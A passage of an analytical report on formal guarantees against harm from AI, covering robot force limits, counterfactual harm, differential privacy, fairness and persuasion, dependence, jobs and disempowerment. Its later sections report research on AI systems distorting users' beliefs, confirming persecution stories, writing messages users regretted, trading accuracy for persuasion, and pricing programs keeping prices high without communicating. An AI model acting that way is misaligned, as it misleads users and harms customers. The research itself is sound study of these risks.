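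Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem partly concerns this dependence on other options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sets out its conditions. A rule should work for any set of individual rankings and produce a consistent collective ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking should place A above B. The collective choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is to let one person decide everything. A similar theorem covers rules that pick a winner or a set of acceptable options.

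Dong and colleagues prove a related result for consent. If a rule judges each option independently of the others, treats all voters alike and meets two other mild conditions, it must be an approval threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a group of 49 people out of 100 can't block an option, however badly it hurts them.

Social choice theory offers several defensible rules for combining harms to different people, and these rules can disagree. Suppose one plan causes 9, 1 and 1 units of harm in three districts, and another causes 4 units in each. The first has the lower total, but the second is better for the worst-off district. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such rules as different normative priorities, and recommends that researchers report who defined a safety boundary and whether it disproportionately suppresses some populations. For a grid, the operator would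 at least have to publish the weights it gives to harms in different districts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this kind of openness about normative assumptions as a main benefit of social choice theory.

A real controller can also choose from infinitely many policies, rather than five options. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures preferences as volumes in the space of possible policies, so that methods such as approval voting still work without listing every policy. But the model must still include each person's losses.

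A more practical worry is that people may answer strategically. Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views truthfully, but in the example with five options, voters in one district could claim to prefer a total blackout to being the only ones cut off. The rule would then remove the plan that cuts them off and leave the other three districts to share the risk. If every district made the same claim, the rule would again block everything.

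Someone first has to decide who votes. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected as a stakeholder, and ask whether to use AI at all before asking how to design it. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group gets. That could work for the residents of four city districts, who are easy to find. But the 100,000 later patients in the drug trial may not be ill yet, so nobody knows whom to ask.

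## Must a harm be physical to be covered by a guarantee?

The restriction to physical systems combines two separate questions, whether a harm is physical and whether anyone can state it precisely enough for a verifier to check. The deaths in Texas were physical, but people disagreed about how many there were and whose heating a controller should have protected. Mathematicians can state a limit on what a published statistic reveals about a woman and prove that a program keeps to it, even though publishing her medical record would do her no bodily injury.

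### From pain to a force limit

Contact limits for robots are probably the best example of a harm that is both. They rest on a dose-response relation, which gives the probability or severity of injury for each size of exposure. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a trial in which 37 people indicated when an impact began to hurt. The researchers fitted the forces to a log-logistic distribution, which has the form

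P(F) = 1/(1 + (F₀/F)ᵇ)

Here P(F) is the share of people who feel pain at force F, F₀ is the force that hurts half of them, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose F₀ is 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, and b is 4. Then 58 newtons hurts 10% of people and 132 newtons hurts 75%.

The researchers used the 75th percentile of their curve so they could compare their results with earlier studies. At that force, three quarters of people already feel pain. The experiments measure how many people feel pain at each force, but someone still has to choose which percentile to use as the limit. Because a robot's permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, lowering it in my example from the 75th percentile to the 10th would cut the speed by more than half.

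People also differ a great deal in how much force causes them pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 29 body parts of 40 men. Depending on the body part, pain began at an average of 24 to 107 newtons and became unbearable at an average of 90 to 430 newtons. For the body part where pain began at the lowest average force, the spread between individuals was about 70% of that average.

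Pain is a proxy for injury. When Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 men for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, they had to assume that pain begins before even a mild injury does. No instrument measures pain directly, so the standard example of a measurable physical harm also depends on people's reports of their own experience.

The limits are also less settled than their use in a standard suggests. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, adopted the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. But *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls most of those limits preliminary because they come from unverified data in a literature survey. Behrens and colleagues propose replacements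 based on their own study of 112 people.

DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, warns that new force limits also need new values for body stiffness, the k in the energy limit F²/2k. If a study raises the force limit by 20% and the tissue is 50% stiffer than the old value, the correct energy limit falls by 4%. An engineer who used the new force limit with the old stiffness would raise the energy limit by 44%.

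Pressure depends on the shape of the tool as well as the force. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force tables typically assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre. If the real area is two square centimetres, the robot may move twice as fast at the same pressure, while a gripper with a narrow edge has to move more slowly. Under the revised standard, therefore, only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

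ISO (2025) also excludes medical uses, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. The data behind its limits came from healthy adults, so they don't cover a child in a kitchen, even though a kitchen is as physical as a factory. Even for bruises, a verifier can use a limit only where someone has done the experiments to establish it.

### Harm compared with what?

A force limit makes no comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but for many harms that comparison is essential. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. The death rate is 20% with either treatment, but only the second kills patients who would have survived untreated.

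Both treatments leave 80 patients in 100 alive. With the first, all 20 who die would have died anyway. With the second, 10 of the 20 would have recovered if the doctor had left them alone. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(action))

where U is how well off the person is and the default is an action chosen for comparison, here no treatment. The benefit is the same expression with the two terms reversed. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the first treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise the survival rate by 0.3, so a specification that covers only survival rates cannot separate them. One that penalises harm can.

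The do-nothing comparison in Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA has this structure, so it needs a causal model as well as outcome statistics. In a trial, 50% of patients would survive without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures are consistent with a treatment that kills nobody who would have lived without it, and with one that kills 20% of all patients, each of whom would have lived without it. A cautious verifier could assume 20%, but with a limit of 5% it would then reject even the harmless treatment.

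The formula does not require the harm to be physical. In another example by Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return whose mean and standard deviation are both $100. Her AI assistant could multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

If the default is to leave Alice's investment alone, multiplying it by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, because any loss becomes 20 times as large. Cancelling it looks safe but has an expected harm of about $51, because she misses the good outcomes. The clever trade has no expected harm. This calculation is as exact as the one for patients and depends just as much on the default.

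Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to defining harm relative to a default action. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has by definition done no harm. They instead use a default level of well-being, so that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one.

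One example is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters count on tips, the default against which harm is judged includes a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default doesn't include one, so the customer does no harm. The sums of money and the causal structure can be the same in both cases. People have to choose the default because no measurement can reveal the right one, but a program can then apply the definition of harm.

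A car crash raises the same problem. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle and steers into a safety fence instead. This injures its driver, Bob, but less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to react, so its model includes only the options of hitting the fence or doing nothing. On their definition, the car harms Bob but does not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had warned him. If he is right and the model includes that third option, the car strictly harms him.

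Bob's injury is physical, and the dispute is about which options the model should include. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the sequel, makes a related criticism of the two-treatments analysis, which compares each treatment only with the default. A patient might die after the first treatment when the second would have cured him, and comparing the first only with no treatment would not show this. *Quantifying Harm* also objects to simply adding up harms across society.

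Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, find a different difficulty when there are several treatments. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, one in six untreated patients dies and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

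At least half of patients do better on the strong drug than untreated, and at least half do better on the weak drug than on the strong one. But at least two thirds do worse on the weak drug than untreated. A hospital could switch from no treatment to the strong drug and then to the weak one, each time helping at least as many patients as it harmed, and still leave most of them worse off than if it had never treated them.

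This is a problem for counting patients, because the count ignores how much each one gains or loses. Richens and colleagues instead weigh the size of the loss. If the hospital also keeps one default throughout, each treatment gets a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. The example is therefore a good reason not to reset the default after every change. Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is harder to answer: nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so the joint distribution the definition needs always depends partly on assumptions.

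### A proof of privacy

Differential privacy is a stronger guarantee than most physical systems can have. It compares databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised program M satisfies it, with parameter ε, if for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With a small ε, the output is almost equally likely whichever database the program used, so it reveals little about the one record.

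Suppose a survey asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person uses a private random draw to answer truthfully with a probability of 75% and falsely otherwise. Someone who cheated is three times as likely to answer yes as someone who did not, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If a tax inspector thought there was a 10% chance that a man had cheated, a yes should raise that to only 25%. A statistician can still estimate how many people cheated, because if 30% have cheated, about 40% will answer yes, and the first figure can be calculated from the second.

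This is a full proof of a guarantee against an entirely non-physical harm. It requires no model of the inspector, because it holds no matter what he already knows or how much computing power he has. The robot shield, by contrast, has to assume a top speed for the worker's hand. A verifier does have to trust the program's source of randomness and the code that adds it, but those are assumptions about a machine rather than about the inspector.

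Differential privacy only limits how much one person's record can affect the results, so it doesn't cover what others learn about her without that record. If a study shows that smokers cost insurers more, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not she took part. If a company collects raw records and adds noise only when it publishes, the proof also doesn't stop the company from misusing those records.

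Protection also weakens with repeated answers. If the man answers the same question ten times with fresh randomness, the factor of 3 can grow to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which leaves him almost no protection. Programs therefore keep a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε across all releases. Someone has to choose that cap, much as someone has to choose a percentile of the pain curve. A larger ε makes the statistics more accurate but gives the people in the database less privacy.

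### Fairness criteria that conflict

A verifier can also check fairness criteria, but a system that satisfies one may be unable to satisfy another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had correctly found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups.

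Chouldechova shows why with an identity that holds for any such tool:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk, and the miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low-risk. The precision, PPV, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend.

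Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%. The tool has a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

If a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve about four months longer on average than their counterparts in the second. A developer could remove this difference by raising the second group's false-positive rate to 30%. The tool would then give that group 210 wrong high-risk labels and 210 correct ones, so its precision there would drop to 50%.

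A better proof or algorithm can't remove the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates unless the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false accusations. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A court can ask for a certificate of either kind of equality, but somebody has to decide which. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

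Each of these criteria is exact, and an auditor can calculate it from records, but several precise definitions of a harm are little help if people disagree about which one matters. This problem is different from the usual objection to social specifications.

### Loss limits and written rules

Financial firms already use rules that a computer can enforce. Suppose a bank requires its trading system to stop buying when the day's losses reach £1 million. A verifier can check the code that blocks the orders. But if the system holds £20 million in shares and the price drops by 10% before anyone can trade, the bank loses £2 million. The rule blocks orders but doesn't cap the losses the bank wants to avoid. Similarly, a speed limit for a robot doesn't fully determine how hard it hits someone.

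To limit the loss itself, the bank could assume that prices never jump by more than 10% and keep its holdings below £10 million. The guarantee then depends on a model of the market and fails if prices jump further. Alternatively, the system could start each day with no shares, spend at most £1 million including fees, never borrow, and never sell shares it doesn't own. Since a share price cannot fall below zero, the system cannot lose more than £1 million, so the bank has a complete guarantee against an economic harm without needing a model of the market.

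The guarantee covers only the bank. A system that sells everything to stay within its limit may push prices down for other investors. It could also make steady profits by misleading customers and never reach the limit. A verifier would need a separate specification for each of these harms, and misleading a customer is much harder to define than losing money.

Automated checks of an AI system's answers against a written policy have a similar gap. An airline might turn its refund policy into logical rules that give a passenger a refund if she cancels within 24 hours or if the airline cancels the flight. When a chatbot answers a customer, software translates the answer into the same logic, and a solver tests whether it follows from the rules. If the chatbot promises a refund to a passenger who cancels after three days, and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, the solver can prove that the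 promise contradicts the policy.

However, the proof applies to the translated answer, and a language model may do the translating. If it mistranslates one answer in 100 and the airline gives 100,000 answers a day, about 1,000 answers a day will differ from what the solver checked. An answer can also follow the policy and still leave a customer worse off, for instance by explaining the rule on vouchers without mentioning that she could have cash. And if the policy is unlawful, the solver will approve answers that state it correctly.

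Even so, these checks can be useful. Wrong statements about refunds are a common non-physical harm. A company can reduce them without a theory of human psychology by narrowing the specification from "never mislead a customer" to "never contradict this document". Engineers similarly narrowed "never hurt the worker" to a table of energy limits.

### Is complete specification impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely, whatever the domain. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the entropy of the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, which measures how uncertain one would be about it without any information. I(O;I) is the mutual information between the true classification and the specification, or how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that

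I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. Young offers only a sketch of a proof, in two steps. True harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would contain all of that information, which is a contradiction.

The first step assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Information theory shows only that I(O;I) cannot exceed H(O), and the two are equal when the specification determines the classification. This can happen even when the classification is external. For example, a laboratory's ban on ten chemicals is external to its robot's software, but an engineer can copy the whole list into that software. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions.

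A better idea is Young's "semantic entropy", which measures how much people's interpretations of a word vary. If half of people take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter include distress and a quarter include financial loss, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. If everyone agreed, it would be zero. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones because people's interpretations of them vary less. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the theorem.

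Young proposes measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about harm labels, and gives an example in which 1,000 triage decisions have an entropy of 0.8 bits. But the entropy would also be about 0.8 bits if everyone agreed on every label and 24% of the decisions were harmful. A high H(O) may therefore mean that people disagree about what counts as harm, or just that harmful and harmless cases are both common.

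Even if the theorem were true, a guarantee would not need a complete specification, because a specification can forbid everything harmful along with some harmless things. A robot that never moves can't hurt anyone by hitting them, even if its owner can't say which movements would have been harmful. Overly broad rules make a system less useful, as with the rule that stopped a robot arm whenever anyone came near. Complete specification matters much more when a system must do whatever is not harmful, or when people treat a narrow certificate as proof that nothing bad can happen.

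Young's examples also include physical harms. Amputating a limb can save a life, and triage may mean choosing between one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. If these cases show that harm is hard to specify, they weaken the case for guarantees in medicine as much as in chatbots.

### Does the measure capture the harm?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, examine how well a number captures the concept behind it. They distinguish a construct, such as socioeconomic status, from the measurement that stands in for it, such as income. Income can understate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. This gap matters more the more strongly a system optimises the measurement, because a measure tends to become less reliable when it is made a target (Goodhart's law).

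One test of a measure is reliability, whether it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. A New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model based on his students' test results. His teaching can hardly have improved that much. A specification that required schools to dismiss teachers who scored below 10 would still be clear, and a verifier could confirm that a school had followed it.

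A measure can be stable and still be wrong, so its validity has to be assessed separately. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether the measure looks plausible, covers the whole concept, agrees with better-established measures, avoids picking up something else, and predicts what it should. They also ask what happens when people use it. None of these questions has a yes-or-no answer that a proof checker could accept.

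Britain's Universal Credit system could harm claimants even when every number was correct. It added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone with a monthly wage of £1,000 could be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, and the system would then record a monthly income of £2,000 and reduce their next benefit payment. A verifier could prove that the system had added the wages and applied the reduction correctly, but the claimant would still be short of money because the system treated two paydays in one month as a higher monthly wage.

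Physical harms can fail the same test. Some US healthcare programmes that offer extra help to the sickest patients estimated need from the cost of past care. Illness is physical and hospitals record costs precisely, but cost was a poor measure of need because Black patients had less access to care, and so cost less, than white patients with the same needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Police records have a similar fault, as with the two unevenly policed districts. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest all the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates will be 50% and 30%. The conflict between fairness criteria in the earlier example could then come entirely from uneven policing.

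Jacobs and Wallach use height, a physical quantity, to show that direct measurement also involves choices. Standing height means little for someone in a wheelchair. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging many reports does not remove the error. However, one can usually resolve doubts about a physical quantity by measuring it with an instrument such as a ruler, and no such instrument exists for teaching ability or socioeconomic status.

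The best remaining reason to favour physical domains is that an engineer who doubts a force limit can repeat the experiment, and people will mostly agree about what the new result means. Where no instrument can measure a harm, developers may be tempted to have a language model rate it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models used as judges. A verifier could enforce an upper limit on such a model's ratings, but the limit would protect people only to the extent that the ratings passed those tests.

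Sorting harms by how well people can formalise them gives a different order from sorting them by whether they are physical:

| Harm | Physical? | How well people can formalise it | What the formal statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a published statistic reveals about one person's record | No | Very well: a full proof against any attacker | Inferences about groups, misuse of raw data, the choice of ε |
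| Pain from contact with a robot | Yes | Well: force limits and a model of the collision | Which percentile to protect, and people unlike those in the trials |
| A trader's own losses | No | Very well if the total stake has a cap, otherwise only relative to a model of prices | Losses to customers and other investors |
| Unequal errors between groups | No | Well for each criterion, but often not for all of them together | Which criterion to choose, and whether the records are accurate |
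| A false statement about a written policy | No | Well once the answer is in logical form | Translation errors, misleading omissions, unfair policies |
| Deaths that a treatment causes | Yes | Partly: the definition is exact, but trials give only a range | The default, and who would have survived without treatment |
| Unmet need for medical care | Yes | Poorly when spending stands in for need | Illness among people who cannot get care |
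| Harmful advice or manipulation | No | Poorly: no agreed limit or default | What the person would otherwise have believed and done |

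## What social, economic and epistemic harm is left without a guarantee?

Engineers can protect a worker's hand from a robot arm because they have a model of how the arm's motion causes injury, an agreed limit on contact energy, and a way to trace a bruise to a particular movement. Most of the harms that critics of AI worry about lack at least one of these three. However, people can define some non-physical harms, including loss of privacy and unequal error rates, as exactly as physical injury.

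### Persuasion

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs and judge for themselves. Some of the best evidence on whether AI systems could cause it comes from persuasion experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI systems with human persuaders.

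In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

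| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI system each tried to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI system by about 21p.

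AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it writes. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, about 37 for unrestricted AI and 12 for the limited version, closely predicted how far opinions moved.

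There is therefore a rough model of persuasion, at least for averages, and a program could easily enforce a word limit. But a verifier lacks an agreed limit on the harm. The same shift on the 100-point scale could come from reading 37 true and relevant facts, which may leave someone better informed, or from reading 37 false ones, which would mislead her.

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. In a pain trial, researchers can base a limit on volunteers' reports because volunteers know when the force starts to hurt. Researchers can't set a limit on deception this way, because people who have been successfully misled don't know it and so can't report it.

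*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger experiment, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. This is another example of Goodhart's law, since a developer who rewards a model for changing minds may get false claims without asking for them.

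The main counter-evidence is that the effects fade. In a September 2026 follow-up to the four experiments, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

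The participants were also paid volunteers. In the first experiment, they typically gave a stranger about 14 minutes of attention, which few political campaigns can count on. But a short-lived effect is enough to influence a vote held the next day. One conversation is also a poor guide to the effect on people who consult the same assistant every day.

Even a large effect would be hard to trace to individuals. Among participants who at first opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. In a group of 100 opponents, AI would persuade at least 14 more than the human persuaders would, but nobody could identify those additional people. Identifying them would be necessary for a specification that forbids an AI system from changing a person's mind when a human adviser would not have done so.

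### Emotional dependence

Research on emotional dependence has a more basic problem with cause and effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

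Participants who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or growing loneliness may have led them to talk more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average drop in loneliness over the four weeks could have been due to the chatbot or to the time of year.

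The random assignments are better evidence about design, and they show that the measures can conflict. After the researchers accounted for time spent, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer required to minimise loneliness would therefore steer people away from personal topics, while one required to minimise dependence would do the opposite. Both differences were small and disappeared among heavier users, but a specification would still have to rank the two harms.

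Researchers can also control the dose directly. A steering vector is an adjustment to a neural network's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait in its answers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used one to make a chatbot more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. The researchers varied the strength of the adjustment and fitted a dose-response curve to people's preferences over 20 daily sessions.

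This looks a lot like the curve that relates force to pain, but a preference for a friendly chatbot isn't an injury, and nobody has agreed on when it becomes one. The unit of dose is also awkward, because a newton is the same for every robot, while a given steering vector setting may affect two networks differently.

Evidence from ordinary use has the opposite weakness, because researchers can see what people type but seldom what happens to them afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant whose maker, Anthropic, employs two of the researchers. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

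Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word and told the user how long to wait before sending them. The researchers classed these as a risk to users' actions rather than their beliefs. There was some evidence of actual harm, including users who regretted sending messages that did not sound like them. But the rates measure potential harm, so a specification based on them would limit a kind of conversation rather than its consequences.

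User approval would be a poor substitute for a guarantee. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that users rated a higher share positively when the potential for these harms was moderate or severe. An assistant trained to win approval could therefore become more harmful while its measured performance improved.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records make employment much easier to measure than dependence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

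Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 890 at the end, 19% fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap.

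Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. One reason to suspect AI is that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use it to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising. But there are several rival explanations:

- **Interest rates.** Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates for the original findings. In the occupation-level comparison, young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes this figure, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.
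- **Remote work.** The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, and an analysis by the New York Fed supports him. Accounting for remote work reduces the 18 points to about 15.
- **Education.** Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to about 9 points. With all three controls it is 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This could mean that AI isn't responsible. It could also mean that AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of the effect it was supposed to isolate.
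- **A weak market for all young people.** The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young workers both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs. It concludes that AI is probably not what is weakening the labour market.

The last point is less contradictory than it seems, because a shift between occupations can produce a large gap without a large rise in unemployment. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

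Such a shift can even exaggerate the gap. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. AI removes 100 of the exposed jobs, and all 100 people find work in the other group. The totals are now 900 and 1,100, so exposed employment is 18% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other group. Yet AI removed only 10% of the exposed jobs, and nobody is unemployed. The size of the harm depends on the default it is compared with, as it does for a patient's treatment or a customer's tip.

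This kind of harm also lacks a traceable cause that a guarantee could address. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. If 10,000 firms each buy an AI system and hire one fewer graduate, 10,000 graduates lose an opportunity. However, no firm has a record of whom it would otherwise have hired, and every AI system may have done exactly what its owner wanted.

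There is no agreed limit on job losses either. Few people would forbid a technology because it reduced employment in some occupations, as tractors and spreadsheets did. A government could decide that a 19% shortfall in employment among young workers is too much, but it would also have to decide how much of that shortfall each of the 10,000 systems may cause.

### High prices without an agreement

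Pricing software can similarly harm customers through a combination of decisions that each look harmless. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle. Each earns £100 a day if both charge a high price, and £60 if both charge a low price. If only one cuts its price, it earns £150 that day.

A shop that cuts its price gains £50 that day. But if the other shop responds by charging the low price for the next two days before returning to the high one, the first shop earns £40 less than usual on each of those days and ends up £30 worse off. Two programs that set prices by trial and error can learn that cuts are unprofitable and leave prices high without exchanging a message.

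In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs in simulated markets consistently ended up charging more than the competitive price. The programs answered a price cut with a temporary period of low prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later looked for the effect at German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

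Critics doubt that the simulations are a good guide to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market whose basic conditions never changed. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. Some programs may also have kept prices high because they stopped experimenting before they found that a lower price would earn more. That would be a different mechanism, although customers would pay too much either way. The petrol evidence comes from a real market, but the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations used software.

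A verifier could correctly prove that two competing pricing programs never communicate with each other, but the proof would not protect customers from high prices. The verifier also could not find the fault by examining one program alone. A program that answers price cuts with its own may look strongly competitive, and it keeps prices high only when its rival has learned to avoid triggering those cuts.

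One could instead cap the price, for example at 20% above cost, which is easy to check if the costs are known. But the harm is the difference between the actual price and the price under competition, and nobody observes the competitive price. One shop might need a 30% margin to cover its rent, while another could overcharge at 10%.

### Gradual disempowerment

Economic harm of this kind affects one market at a time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that similar harm could affect a whole society, with people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks power. They write that societal systems can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows "the local specification of its goals". Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, co-wrote the paper.

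Their starting point is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies mostly depend on people to make and buy their products. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture has always depended on human writers, artists and audiences. If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

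Competition could produce this outcome without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may face the same pressure from its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. AI halves the revenue from those taxes, and new taxes on AI companies make up the loss. The budget still balances, the tax software makes no mistakes, and the government can pay benefits to everyone who lost a job. But the share of revenue that comes from citizens' wages and spending has fallen to 40%, while many more citizens rely on government payments. A verifier for the tax software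 would have no variable for this change.

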